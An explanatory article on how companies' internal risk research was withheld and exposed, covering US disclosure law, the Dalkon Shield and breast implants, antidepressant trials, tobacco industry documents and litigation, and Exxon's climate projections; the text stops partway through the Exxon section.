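# How companies' withheld risk research came to light, and what would work against AI developers

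## What counts as withholding risk research, and when must a firm disclose it?

Companies study the harm their products may cause. Drug makers run trials that detect side effects, chemical makers dose laboratory animals, social media firms survey their users, and AI developers test whether a model will help someone break into a computer network. The law requires some of this work, and firms do the rest voluntarily. Either way, the firm usually learns of a problem before anyone else does and then has to decide whom to tell. Over several decades, US companies have faced accusations that they told too few people or told them the wrong thing. Examples include cigarette makers on smoking and disease, Exxon on climate change, Merck on its painkiller Vioxx, and Meta on its products' effects on teenagers. AI developers now face similar decisions about the risks they find.

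Internal risk research is any study, test, data analysis or incident review that a firm makes of harm its own product or activity may cause. US chemical law uses a similarly broad term, "health and safety study". The Environmental Protection Agency explains in *Data Development and Information Collection to Assess Risks* that the term is meant broadly and covers all research on a chemical's effects on human health or the environment, including studies of patients, studies of workers' exposure and laboratory toxicology. A broad definition matters because damaging evidence often looks nothing like a scientific paper. In *Commons Ignorance*, the law professor Wendy Wagner (2004) recounts that employees of A.H. Robins began to worry that the string of the company's contraceptive device, the Dalkon Shield, could carry bacteria into the uterus. A staff scientist examined 303 used strings and found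 defects in all but 35. Company officials swore that Robins kept no written record of the results.

Withholding risk research means keeping it from people who would act on it, whether customers, doctors, regulators or investors. This is easiest when the harm is hard to see. When a drunk driver hits someone, everyone knows that the driving caused the injury. Soldiers exposed to Agent Orange in Vietnam had no such clue. According to Wagner, the herbicide's makers understood that its dioxin could damage health, but the veterans and the government that bought it did not.

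### Four kinds of withholding

Wagner's notes on the Dalkon Shield and on Dow Corning's silicone breast implants give an example of each kind. She draws on court opinions, lawsuit documents and books about the litigation, so her accounts lean towards the plaintiffs.

- Silence: the firm has a finding and tells nobody outside. Eight months after it began to sell the Dalkon Shield, Robins started a two-year study in baboons, in which some animals suffered a perforated uterus and one died, and it never gave the study to the medical profession.
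- Partial publication: the firm releases the comfortable part. Dow Corning's implants seemed to work properly in four dogs after six months, but after two years inflammation pointed to an immune reaction; the company published years later and left the bad result out.
- Public statements that contradict internal findings: a Dow Corning study of 1974 indicated that silicone could trigger strong immune reactions, and the company denied such a reaction at a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hearing in 1991.
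- Stopping a study, or never starting it: by Wagner's account the implant maker refused to research what silicone does inside the body, even when the FDA insisted, although its own early evidence suggested that the implants leaked.

The last of these is withholding only in a loose sense, since nobody can hand over a result that does not exist. The term seems fair when the firm already had a warning sign and chose not to follow it up, but not when nobody had any reason to look. This is also the hardest kind to catch. Once a finding is in a company's files, a court may be able to order its disclosure, and some rules require the firm to report it. Wagner therefore argues that a manufacturer is better off ignorant unless an enforceable rule requires the research. Her later article, *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2023), applies the argument to injury lawsuits. Plaintiffs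 need scientific evidence to claim that a product caused their illness, so Wagner writes that a corporation that controls the science can hold off liability by controlling what anyone can prove.

### Honest disputes and ordinary secrets

Withholding differs from a scientific dispute in whether outsiders can see the evidence. When a company publishes its data and argues that an effect is too small to matter, outsiders can check the argument and reject it, which they can't do if the company keeps the data private. A firm can therefore be wrong about a risk without withholding anything, and it can withhold a finding that later research overturns.

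In practice the line is less clear. An early result may be too weak to publish, and one researcher's worried memo is not the company's considered view, as companies often say when such a memo comes out. A stronger sign of withholding is that staff treat a risk as settled in internal documents while the firm's spokesmen call it unproven.

Trade secrecy protects a recipe or a process because a competitor could copy it. A finding that the product injures people gives a competitor much less to copy, and Congress has excluded most health and safety data from trade-secret protection under the environmental statutes. Some information is both a trade secret and safety data, because the identity of a chemical is part of the recipe and also the first thing a doctor needs to know. The exclusion was also less effective than one would expect. When Wagner wrote in 2004, a firm generally had only to stamp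 a document "confidential", the EPA usually treated the claim as valid until someone filed a public-records request, and firms faced no penalty for claiming too much. An official who wrongly released a real trade secret risked up to a year in prison, which gave officials a reason to err toward secrecy.

### The default: no general duty to speak

US law imposes no general duty to publish what one knows. The usual authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiarella v. United States* (1980), a securities fraud case rather than a product safety one. Chiarella worked for a financial printer in New York. He figured out from documents with disguised names which companies were about to receive takeover bids, bought their shares and made a little over $30,000 in 14 months. The Court overturned his conviction, applying the common-law rule that a person who stays silent before a deal commits fraud only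 if he had a duty to speak. That duty comes from a relationship of trust between the parties, not merely from having better information.

Most of the exceptions apply to people who have already said something. *Chapter 1-6 Fraud by Non-Disclosure*, from a legal handbook, lists a special relationship, a partial disclosure that leaves a false impression, and new information that makes an earlier statement untrue. A Texas appeals court, in a decision summarized on the legal publishing site JD Supra, held that any such duty to disclose in a commercial deal arises before the parties complete it. By that reasoning, a seller who discovers a danger a year after the sale has not defrauded the buyer by keeping quiet, though the seller may well owe a warning under other law.

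A case about tractors shows how the default affects knowledge of a physical hazard. International Harvester built gasoline tractors with the fuel tank in front of the driver, above and behind the engine. If the cap came off while the tractor was hot, fuel could shoot up to 20 feet into the air and catch fire. The company described the fire hazard in a 1958 service bulletin but did not distribute it properly. Later manuals and decals told operators to leave a hot cap alone, but they reached few owners of older tractors and did not mention that fuel could shoot out. In August 1980 Harvester wrote to about 630,000 customers, explained the danger and offered a free new cap, as part of a programme that cost about $2.8 million. By then one person had died and at least eleven had been burned.

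The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, brought a case against Harvester before an administrative judge, who found the company's silence both deceptive and unfair. Harvester answered that geysering could not happen if the operator tightened a cap in good condition and did not remove it while the engine was hot or running. It counted one incident per 500 million hours of operation, and it had begun planning its warning programme in 1979, before the investigation started.

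On review, the FTC's *In the Matter of International Harvester Company* (1984) overturned the finding of deception. The Commission distinguished three situations:

- A half-truth is deceptive: the seller makes a claim and leaves out the fact that would correct it, as when an advertiser promises that a tonic cures tiredness but does not mention that tiredness usually has some other cause.
- An implied claim can be deceptive too, because merely offering goods for sale implies that they are reasonably fit for use and free of gross safety hazards.
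- A "pure omission" is not deceptive. Here the seller says nothing about a subject, in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning.

Over more than 40 years, roughly 1.3 million tractors had twelve injury accidents, a rate of less than 0.001 percent. The tractors were therefore reasonably fit for use, and the sale implied nothing false. The Commission gave two reasons for leaving pure omissions out of deception law. First, buyers may hold mistaken beliefs about anything (one of its examples was a food canner's policy on trade with Chile), so no seller could correct them all. Second, silence on a subject is not usually deliberate.

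Harvester still lost, because the Commission found its silence unfair. That finding requires more proof: a serious injury to consumers that no benefit outweighed and that they could not reasonably have avoided. Farmers knew that opening a hot tank was bad practice but not that it could drench them in burning fuel, and some had loosened the cap many times without trouble. The Commission issued no order, because the 1980 letters had already done what an order could do.

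So a firm can break the law by staying silent about a known hazard, even if it never lies. But a letter warning farmers was enough to meet Harvester's obligation, and the company didn't have to show them its engineering files. Most of the duties that follow also require a firm to warn people without requiring it to show them the research.

### Where the duties come from

Since no general duty exists, whether a firm must disclose a finding depends on which particular body of law it falls under.

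| Source of the duty | Who receives the information | What the firm must provide |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability (the duty to warn) | Users of the product | A warning strong enough for the danger |
| Drug and chemical rules | A regulator | Specified studies, and reports of certain risks |
| Consumer-protection law | Customers | Facts that correct a misleading impression or let people avoid a serious hazard |
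| Securities law | Investors | Facts that keep the firm's statements from misleading, plus items that the rules list |

Only the drug and chemical rules regularly cover the research itself. The EPA collects unpublished health and safety studies, and section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires chemical companies to report substantial risks to the agency. This is a standing duty to report, meaning that a firm must hand over risk information as soon as it has it, without waiting for a request. But such rules apply only to particular products and activities. Wagner found that outside them, manufacturers mostly had no obligation to study the harm they might be doing, let alone report it.

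Under consumer-protection law, whether a seller must disclose a hazard depends on how large the hazard is and what the seller has said. The FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception lists the sale of hazardous products "without adequate disclosures" among practices found deceptive, but the tractor decision a year later put rare hazards under the slower unfairness test. Securities law draws a similar line. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) holds that investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, though they can still sue over half-truths. The Court's definition of a pure omission is nearly the same as the FTC's from forty years earlier. A separate statute also creates liability for omitting required facts from a registration statement, which a company files to register securities for sale.

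### How research gets out, and five tests for the routes

Outsiders have a few ways to get research that a firm does not volunteer. During discovery, a stage of a US lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, though a judge may issue a protective order limiting who may see the documents. Attorney-client privilege, however, lets a firm withhold confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. An agency can send a civil investigative demand (often called a subpoena in the press), which is a binding order to produce documents or testimony before anyone has filed a lawsuit. An employee can also blow the whistle without a legal order by taking what she knows, sometimes with documents, to a regulator, a legislator or a journalist.

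These routes differ a good deal in what they deliver, and five tests help to compare them.

1. Does the route reach the research itself? Harvester's customers got a warning, which is worth having, but it would not have told them what the company's engineers had found or when.
2. How fast does it work? The measure is the exposure lag, the time between a firm's learning of a risk and outsiders' learning that it knew. In the tractor case, counting from the 1958 bulletin to the FTC's complaint of October 1980, it was about 22 years.
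3. How complete is the result? An employee can carry out only what she can open and copy, while a court order can cover whole departments over many years, minus whatever the lawyers hold back as privileged. A few documents may be enough to show that a firm knew something and still leave unclear how sure it was.
4. Does the public see the research, or only an official? A regulator who reads a study can act on it, but a doctor or a rival scientist cannot check what the regulator may not release.
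5. What sets the route in motion? A lawsuit needs an injured person who suspects the cause, and an agency's demand needs an official who suspects enough to ask. A leak needs an employee who is willing to risk her job. A standing duty to report needs none of these people, only a firm that obeys it.

### The cases nobody knows about

Every known case of withholding was exposed, so a collection of these cases can show how exposure happened but not how often withholding succeeds. It also cannot show how often any route to exposure fails, because for each leak that reached a newspaper, many employees may have considered leaking and kept quiet, or none may have.

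Antidepressants are a rare case in which outsiders can see a full set of trials, including unpublished ones. Companies register with the FDA the trials that they put forward as evidence for approval, so, as *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains, outsiders can learn that a trial took place even if no journal published it. Erick Turner and colleagues compared those records with the published literature for 12 drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that they found 74 trials, 23 of which had unpublished results. The unpublished share ranged from zero for fluoxetine to 67% for bupropion. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials positive, and only one of those was unpublished, which leaves 22 unpublished among the other 36.

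Even when every trial of a drug was published, the articles could still overstate its effect. The effect in the FDA's data was 10% smaller than in the published articles for fluoxetine and 41% smaller for nefazodone. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) has since extended the comparison to newer trials.

These figures do not carry over directly to internal risk research. They measure how well drugs work rather than the harm they cause, and the regulator had the results all along. An article may also be missing because a journal rejected it. Still, the figures show how lopsided a public record can be in a case where the missing results could be counted.

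The evidence from the chemical industry is rougher, and concerns research that the regulator itself lacked. In 1991 the EPA announced a one-time programme to collect old studies that companies should have reported under section 8(e). Companies had told the agency that its very high penalties discouraged them from searching their files for such studies (EPA 1991). With penalties much reduced, they handed over 11,000 studies, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years, according to Wagner. That figure overstates the number of concealed dangers, because an amnesty encourages firms to submit anything doubtful. But the duty to report had been in force the whole time, and no scandal had shown outsiders how many unreported studies companies held.

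The same gap distorts estimates of how quickly withheld research comes to light. The lag can be measured only after someone exposes the research, so an average from exposed cases leaves out all research that is still secret and will probably be too short.

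## What did the cigarette makers know, and how did their files become public?

In the early 1950s several scientific studies linked cigarettes to lung cancer. In one, from 1953, American researchers produced tumours in mice by painting tar from cigarette smoke on their skin. The cigarette makers responded on January 4, 1954 with a joint advertisement in newspapers around the United States, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". Every leading US manufacturer except Liggett signed it. The signers called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and said they believed their products were not injurious. They also promised to fund research into tobacco and health through a new joint committee, led by a scientist of national repute with a board of outside scientists to advise him.

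The promise hurt the companies decades later. They had told the public they would support research into the question and cooperate with health officials, so they could not claim to have merely stayed silent.

*Decades of Deceit* (1999) gives the fullest account of how the cigarette makers kept the promise. In it, Ciresi, Walburn and Sutton describe the lawsuit in which they represented the state of Minnesota against the industry. They give an archive number for each company document they quote, so anyone can check the wording, but they chose the documents as lawyers for one side.

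### The Council for Tobacco Research

The joint committee later took the name Council for Tobacco Research. It made grants to outside scientists with the approval of its scientific advisory board. In 1970 the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, advertised that the companies supported totally independent research whose findings "are not secret".

People inside the industry had a lower opinion of the council. British tobacco researchers who toured the US companies in 1958 concluded that it paid for fundamental research with little relevance to the problem, and scientists at Liggett and Lorillard told them bluntly that its work was largely without value. In 1974 Alexander Spears, a senior scientist at Lorillard, wrote to his company's president that the industry had chosen its joint research programmes for purposes such as public relations and use in lawsuits, rather than for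 specific scientific goals. A year later the council's director, Addison Yeaman, called it "the best and cheapest insurance the tobacco industry can buy".

Industry lawyers also ran a second channel, called special projects, that bypassed the advisory board. Ciresi and colleagues write that the lawyers picked some of these projects to produce publishable results that would help in court, and put research that might incriminate smoking into a separate class, "lawyers' special projects", which they did not intend to publish. A Liggett document they quote gives a milder account of the sorting, in which a proposal became a council project if the council's scientific director liked it and a lawyers' project if he did not.

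A special master appointed by the Minnesota court to examine the disputed documents found that the council had mainly served public relations. But he left the ordinary grants approved by the advisory board out of his findings of fraud. So the council probably did fund honest science, though such work could still serve the companies' purpose if it dealt with side questions. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the industry set out to create a scientific controversy, and that the programme depended on giving academics a conflict of interest. A 1972 Tobacco Institute memorandum described a similar strategy, which the industry had followed for nearly twenty years, of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it".

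### Cancer and nicotine, in private and in public

The contrast is sharpest at R.J. Reynolds. In 1953, before the Frank Statement, Reynolds chemist Claude Teague surveyed the published research and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a relationship between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. The company's outside lawyers later recorded that the law department had advised against circulating the survey, and that Teague believed the general counsel wanted the copies collected and destroyed. In 1959 another Reynolds scientist, Alan Rodgman, saw "a distinct possibility" that certain hydrocarbons the company had identified in cigarette smoke would cause cancer in the human airways. By 1962 he judged the evidence against cigarette smoke "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant".

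Reynolds said the opposite in public for decades. In advertisements it bought in 1983, it described the link between smoking and lung cancer as an open controversy. In its answers to the Minnesota plaintiffs, it still denied that scientists had established that smoking causes any type of cancer.

Teague and Rodgman were only two scientists, but the British visitors of 1958 reported that many others in the American industry shared their opinion. The visitors had come partly to find out how far people in the industry accepted that smoking causes lung cancer. Everyone they met accepted it except one man, who did not formally belong to any tobacco company. Scientists and officials at several companies expressed this view in conversation, but no board of directors voted on it. At Philip Morris, the head of research, Helmut Wakeham, read the Surgeon General's report of 1964, which concluded that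 smoking causes lung cancer in men, and recommended that the company accept its findings for internal technical purposes. The industry meanwhile gave the public a pamphlet claiming that the report had failed to establish cause and effect.

The companies took even longer to admit that nicotine was addictive. In 1963 Yeaman, then general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote, "We are, then, in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". When the Surgeon General declared nicotine addictive in 1988, the Tobacco Institute replied that such claims contradicted common sense.

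Much of this hidden knowledge was that the companies' own scientists found published studies convincing, but some of it came from original research. In 1967 Reynolds opened an animal laboratory, which its staff called the mouse house, and early results showed emphysema in mice that had inhaled smoke. In 1970 the company shut the laboratory and dismissed 26 scientists, citing business reasons. British American Tobacco (BAT), the parent of Brown & Williamson, gave a different explanation in a memorandum: the heads of the US companies had a tacit agreement not to do biological research in-house, and the president of Philip Morris had complained to his counterpart at Reynolds. The special master found that the companies had not rebutted the inference of a "gentleman's agreement".

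Liggett went further and tried to develop a safer cigarette. The Democratic staff of the House Committee on Government Reform and Oversight obtained some of its lawyers' papers and described them in *Secret Attorney-Client Documents Are Evidence of Potential Crimes or Fraud* (1997). By the end of 1978, Liggett had spent $13 million on a programme of animal tests that began with an outside laboratory in 1954. It learned which part of the smoke did most to start tumours in mice, and found that palladium, a metal, kept much of that part from forming. Tobacco treated with palladium and nitrate produced up to 100% fewer cancerous tumours than untreated tobacco. These results may not hold for smokers, but the lawyers themselves predicted "major health benefits". The general counsel warned that selling such a cigarette would imply that Liggett's other brands were dangerous, and Liggett never marketed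 it. The staff could only infer that the legal advice was the reason.

At least one example in the plaintiffs' account is weaker. Philip Morris ended a programme of nicotine research in 1984 and dismissed the scientist who ran it, Victor DeNoble. Ciresi and colleagues quote a law firm's document that attributes this to a critical legal analysis of his work. But according to the same document, the lawyers sent the analysis in July, after DeNoble had lost his job in the spring.

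### Why smokers kept losing

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in the 1950s, and into the 1990s the companies had paid them no damages or settlements.

The early cases depended on two questions: whether smoking had caused the plaintiff's cancer, and whether the company could have foreseen it. The family of a smoker named Lartigue lost a 1960 trial against Reynolds, and the judge was satisfied that the jury had never reached the second question. The appeals court added in 1963 that a manufacturer does not insure its customers "against the unknowable". Reynolds had Teague's survey and several of Rodgman's reports in its files at the time. Ciresi and colleagues write that such documents would surely have changed the verdict. That seems too confident about causation, because the jury could already weigh the published studies. It seems right about foreseeability, because a company's own memorandum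 is much better evidence of what it could foresee than any journal article.

By the 1980s cigarette packs had carried warnings for years, and the companies added the defence that everybody knew the risks, so people who smoked had chosen to. The obvious reply was that smokers were addicted. A Tobacco Institute employee noted in 1980 that the industry could not defend smoking as a free choice if the smoker was addicted. But the best evidence of what the companies knew about addiction was in their files.

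Obtaining the files was too expensive for a single injured smoker's case. A lawyer for Reynolds explained in 1988 that the company won by making the other side spend all of its money. The companies resisted each request for documents until a judge ordered them to comply. They also obtained protective orders that kept one plaintiff's lawyers from sharing documents with the next, so every case had to start over. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, a New Jersey case of the 1980s, a smoker's lawyers obtained several thousand pages. In 1993, after ten years of this litigation, their firm asked to withdraw because of the expense.

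At that point, the companies' files seemed to outsiders to hold little damaging evidence. In 1992 the legal scholar Robert Rabin wrote that new lawsuits might turn up egregious evidence of a cover-up, but he thought this unlikely. Such evidence came out within two years.

### A paralegal and a research director

Merrell Williams, a paralegal for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson, took about 4,000 pages from the company's files, which became public in 1994. That was roughly three times the 1,350 pages the company had produced in all its lawsuits up to then.

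A set of the papers reached Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *The move to open*, a medical librarian's account of her profession's part in opening up research, reports that Glantz deposited the papers in the university library to protect them and let other researchers use them, that the industry sued, and that the university won. In 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* devoted an issue to analyses of the documents by Glantz and his colleagues.

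The second insider, Jeffrey Wigand, had directed research at Brown & Williamson until the company dismissed him in 1993. He knew from experience how the company treated nicotine and how its lawyers dealt with scientific records. In November 1995 he testified for a lawsuit by the state of Mississippi. The *Wall Street Journal* published his testimony in January 1996. In February CBS broadcast an interview with him that it had held back for fear of being sued over his confidentiality agreement. Brown & Williamson denied his allegations, attacked his character and sued him for breaking the agreement.

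The leaked papers came from one company and its British affiliates, so they could not show what Philip Morris or Reynolds knew. But other lawyers learned from them what kinds of documents to ask for.

### Thirty-five million pages

In August 1994 Minnesota and the health insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Minnesota sued the whole industry. Mississippi had sued a little earlier, and most other states followed.

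The states had several advantages over a sick smoker who sued. They sued for the cost of treating smokers, so the companies could not argue that the plaintiff had chosen to smoke. Minnesota relied partly on consumer-protection statutes, and the special master noted that these did not require the state to prove that anyone had relied on the companies' statements. A state could also keep litigating for years, when a small law firm would run out of money. The timing also helped, because the states could start from the New Jersey documents and the Williams papers.

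The companies first offered Minnesota only the documents they had already produced elsewhere. The state refused, although many observers thought these would be enough. Brown & Williamson objected that "smoking and health" was vague. After sixteen months of litigation, the state obtained basic entries from the indexes that industry lawyers had made of their own files, and learned from them which documents existed.

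| Company | Pages produced before the Minnesota case | Pages produced in it |
|---|---|---|
| Brown & Williamson | 1,350 | more than 4 million |
| Philip Morris | about 140,000 | more than 6 million |
| BAT (British companies) | none | several million |
| All defendants | several million | about 35 million |

Williams's 4,000 pages were about one page in 9,000 of that total. The companies still held back more than 230,000 documents as privileged, and the court ordered them to release about 39,000 of these, mostly on scientific research and public statements. They appealed as far as the U.S. Supreme Court, which on April 6, 1998, refused to intervene. The companies also gave these documents to Congress under a subpoena, and Congress published them on a website.

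Rodgman wrote the report "Lung Cancer – Smoking Studies" at Reynolds in 1955, and outsiders first saw it in 1998, an exposure lag of 43 years. The lag would be 39 years if counted to the Williams leak, but that leak showed what a different company had known. The risk became official much earlier, with the Surgeon General's report of 1964. Ciresi and colleagues concede that Rodgman's reports look fairly innocuous now, but argue that publishing them in the 1950s would have had dramatic effects. Nobody can test that, but in the nine years between Rodgman's report and the Surgeon General's, cigarettes were sold to people who had been told that the question was open. After 1964 the secrecy mattered more for lawsuits and for addiction, on which the Surgeon General did not issue a finding until 1988.

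The parties settled on May 8, 1998, just before the case went to the jury. The state was to receive an estimated $6.1 billion over 25 years, and the insurer $469 million over five years. The companies also accepted a ban on material misrepresentations and on marketing cigarettes to children.

### The companies' defence

Because of the settlement, no Minnesota jury decided whether the companies had committed fraud. The rulings in that case concern which documents the companies had to hand over, and a plaintiff needs less proof to win such a ruling than to win a verdict.

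The companies maintained throughout that science had not proved that smoking causes disease. Geoffrey Bible, the chief executive of Philip Morris, testified in March 1998 that he did not know whether anybody had died from smoking. He also testified that he felt everybody in the world believed smoking causes disease. The industry's two main defences, that the link was unproven and that everybody already believed in it, were hard to reconcile.

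The companies argued that Minnesota's lawyers had "cherry-picked" incriminating pages and ignored the ones that would clear them. This is a fair worry about any selection from 35 million pages. The special master answered that the companies had not disputed the content of the documents and had not produced anything from their own files to show that the selection was unrepresentative, although they were better placed than anyone to do so.

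The cigarette makers also complained about confidentiality, but the Minnesota courts ordered the documents released anyway. *Once-Secret Files May Torch Tobacco Defense*, an April 1998 article in The Christian Science Monitor, quoted Greg Little, a Philip Morris lawyer, who warned that the release sent a "chilling message" to lawyers with unpopular clients. Bill Tilton, a St. Paul trial lawyer, told the newspaper that some of the documents merely showed good lawyering, although he thought others could justify criminal charges.

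### How the files stayed public

Documents can go back to the defendant when a lawsuit ends. Minnesota's settlement prevented that by keeping open two depositories, one in Minneapolis for the American companies and one in Guildford, England, for BAT. The public was to have access for ten years, according to *The “Ultimate Prize” for Big Tobacco*, a study of cigarette smuggling that draws on the Guildford files. In November 1998 the largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states. It required them to put the documents on the internet and keep adding to them until 2010, according to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*. The agreement also dissolved the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute.

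These duties all had end dates, but the archive is permanent because the UCSF library, which had already defended the Williams papers, collected the files and put them online. *Tobacco is “our industry and we must support it”*, a study of the industry in Zimbabwe, reported that the collection held more than 14 million documents.

The archive of cigarette makers' files is incomplete. The UCSF Industry Documents Library's *Privileged and Confidential Documents* explains that companies must list documents they claim are privileged or trade secrets, but need not post them. Researchers can therefore see that such a document exists but can't read it. The archive also covers mainly the firms that American plaintiffs sued. Japan Tobacco did not take part in the Master Settlement Agreement, so it had no duty under it to open its files.

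### United States v. Philip Morris

The federal government had sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act. Congress wrote that law to fight organised crime, but it also allows civil suits, and the government could use it to treat fifty years of statements by several companies as a single scheme to defraud. This time there was no settlement, and Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury for about nine months in 2004 and 2005.

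In July 2004, before the trial opened, the court partly granted a government request to punish Philip Morris for spoliation, the loss or destruction of evidence. The court faulted eleven executives and officers "at the highest corporate level", according to the Department of Justice's history of the case.

On August 17, 2006, Kessler ruled in an opinion of about 1,700 pages that the companies had deceived the American public for more than fifty years. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* quotes her finding that "they suppressed research, they destroyed documents". The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* imposes liability under two parts of the statute, which cover running an enterprise through a pattern of racketeering and conspiring to do so. Kessler found Philip Morris, Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and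 a BAT company liable, but not Liggett. The losing companies appealed, and three appeals judges unanimously upheld the finding of liability and most of the remedies.

Despite her findings against the companies, Kessler awarded no money for a programme to help smokers quit. Government lawyers had at one stage demanded $130 billion for such a programme. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that they later cut their demands to $14.5 billion, including $10 billion for the programme. JURIST's *Judge rules tobacco industry liable in racketeering lawsuit* (2006) reports that an appeals court had already ruled that the statute allowed only forward-looking remedies, meaning orders that prevent future violations.

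Most of what she did order concerned information. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, the companies had to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar", and keep publishing their internal documents from US smoking and health lawsuits for 15 years. They also had to publish corrective statements on the health effects of smoking, on addiction, on "light" cigarettes, on their manipulation of nicotine and on second-hand smoke. Appeals delayed the statements for more than a decade. They ran in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

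## What did Exxon's climate scientists find, and was it hidden?

In July 1977 James Black, a scientist at the oil company Exxon, briefed its Management Committee on the greenhouse effect, the process by which carbon dioxide from burning oil, coal and gas warms the planet. One of his graphs, by the climate scientist J. Murray Mitchell, showed the Earth becoming hotter than at any time in at least 150,000 years. Mitchell had published it four months earlier. Much of the later argument about what Exxon hid arises because its leaders heard this in private from their own employee, while the science behind it was already public.

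### The research

In 1981, Exxon's planning department made its own projections of future temperatures, and a 1982 briefing on the greenhouse effect included a graph of them. Exxon marked the briefing proprietary and circulated it widely among its managers.

Company scientists then built climate models, typically with academic co-authors. A model from the mid-1980s calculated how much the oceans would delay warming by storing heat, and the Exxon scientist who led the work described it internally as "state of the art". A later model linked the carbon cycle, other greenhouse gases, temperature and sea level. The research continued after Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil.

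Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, tested how good these forecasts were. They collected 32 internal documents from 1977 to 2002 and 72 peer-reviewed publications by company scientists from 1982 to 2014. Among these, seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003 gave both a projected temperature path and the carbon dioxide levels behind it. Some contained separate forecasts for high and low emissions, so there were 16 projections in all. Twelve came from models that company scientists had built or run, and the other four came from outside researchers.

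### How the forecasts compare with the weather that followed

The first test compared projected and observed rates of warming. Supran and colleagues fitted a straight line through each projection and another through the observed temperatures, from the year of the document up to 2019 at the latest. They counted a projection as accurate if the two slopes were statistically indistinguishable. Ten of the 16 projections met this standard. Of the rest, four showed too little warming and two showed too much.

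This test can fail a good model for the wrong reason, because a scientist may understand the climate well and still misjudge how much fuel people will burn. The second test therefore measured warming against radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre:

implied warming per doubling of carbon dioxide = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

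The figure 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On this measure, 12 of the 16 projections were accurate. The paper's overall figure ranges from 63 to 83% because the projections can be counted in different ways. The low figure is 10 of 16 projections, and the high figure is 10 of 12, with each graph or table counted only once.

The study also gave each projection a skill score, because a pass-or-fail result shows little about how close a forecast came. The score compares the projection's typical error with the error of a forecast of no change in temperature. It is usually calculated as one minus the projection's error divided by the no-change forecast's error. If the projection misses by 0.2°C and the no-change forecast by 0.6°C, the score is 1 − 0.2/0.6, or 67%. A perfect projection scores 100%, and a score below zero means the projection did worse than the no-change forecast.

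The 16 projections scored an average of 67% both for temperature over time and for temperature against forcing. Those that ExxonMobil's scientists modelled themselves averaged 72% and 75%, respectively. The 1982 planning graph scored 82% for temperature over time, although it narrowly failed the accuracy test. Black's 1977 briefing included a projection that predicted too much warming and, for temperature against forcing, did worse than a forecast of no warming.

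Supran and colleagues compared these results with an earlier assessment of 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007, which had an average skill of 69%. The company's projections averaged 0.20 ± 0.04°C of warming per decade, and the outside ones averaged 0.19 ± 0.03°C. Two of the 18 outside projections were also in the ExxonMobil set, but removing them hardly changed the result. The forecasts NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 had skill scores between 38 and 66% for temperature over time.

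Comparing Exxon's estimates with those of outside scientists is more informative than checking their accuracy, because a forecast from 1982 can turn out right by luck, and nobody could have known then that it would. Exxon's estimates matched the best available at the time, with similar uncertainty (±21%, against ±16% for the independent models). Exxon's range excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming.

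Two of the study's three authors had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, as the paper discloses. All three could use only internal documents that had become public. Neither point affects the calculations, which use methods other researchers had already applied to academic models.

### What the company told the public

A 1988 Exxon memo set out a public-affairs strategy to "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Supran and colleagues compared later public statements with the company's research.

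| Subject | In the company's research | In public |
|---|---|---|
| Whether models are any use | Projections about as skilful as those of outside scientists | Chief executive Lee Raymond, 1999: "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation" |
| When human-caused warming would be detectable | Around 2000, give or take five years (median of 11 documents, 1979–1985) | The company, 2004: uncertainties still limited "objective, quantitative determinations regarding the human role" |
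| Carbon dioxide at 600 parts per million rather than 450 | About 1.3°C more warming, from the 1982 graph | Chief executive Rex Tillerson, 2015: "the models simply are not that good" |
| A coming ice age | Warming would overwhelm any natural cooling (1977 briefing) | Press release, 2001: "people were concerned about global cooling" in the 1970s |

In the early 1980s, a cautious scientist could fairly say that nobody had yet detected human-caused warming, and Exxon's own scientists did not expect anyone to detect it until about 2000. In 1995, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, announced that a human effect on temperature had been detected. All the public statements in the table came after that, so the company was contradicting the IPCC as well as its own scientists.

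The statement about cooling is the weakest of the four examples. Some people in the 1970s did worry about an ice age, and about 14% of the relevant papers published between 1965 and 1977 predicted cooling. The press release was misleading because it implied that scientists had been evenly split or had changed their minds.

### The 2015 reporting

Exxon's internal discussions of climate change became public in autumn 2015, when InsideClimate News, an environmental news site, and the Los Angeles Times published separate investigations. Reporters used archived company papers and interviews with former employees. InsideClimate News spent eight months on its series, according to the encyclopedia site Surf Wiki. Grist's *Poor Exxon says it's been unfairly attacked for its climate record* summarizes the series as reporting that Exxon had discussed global warming frankly for a decade and then changed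 direction in 1989.

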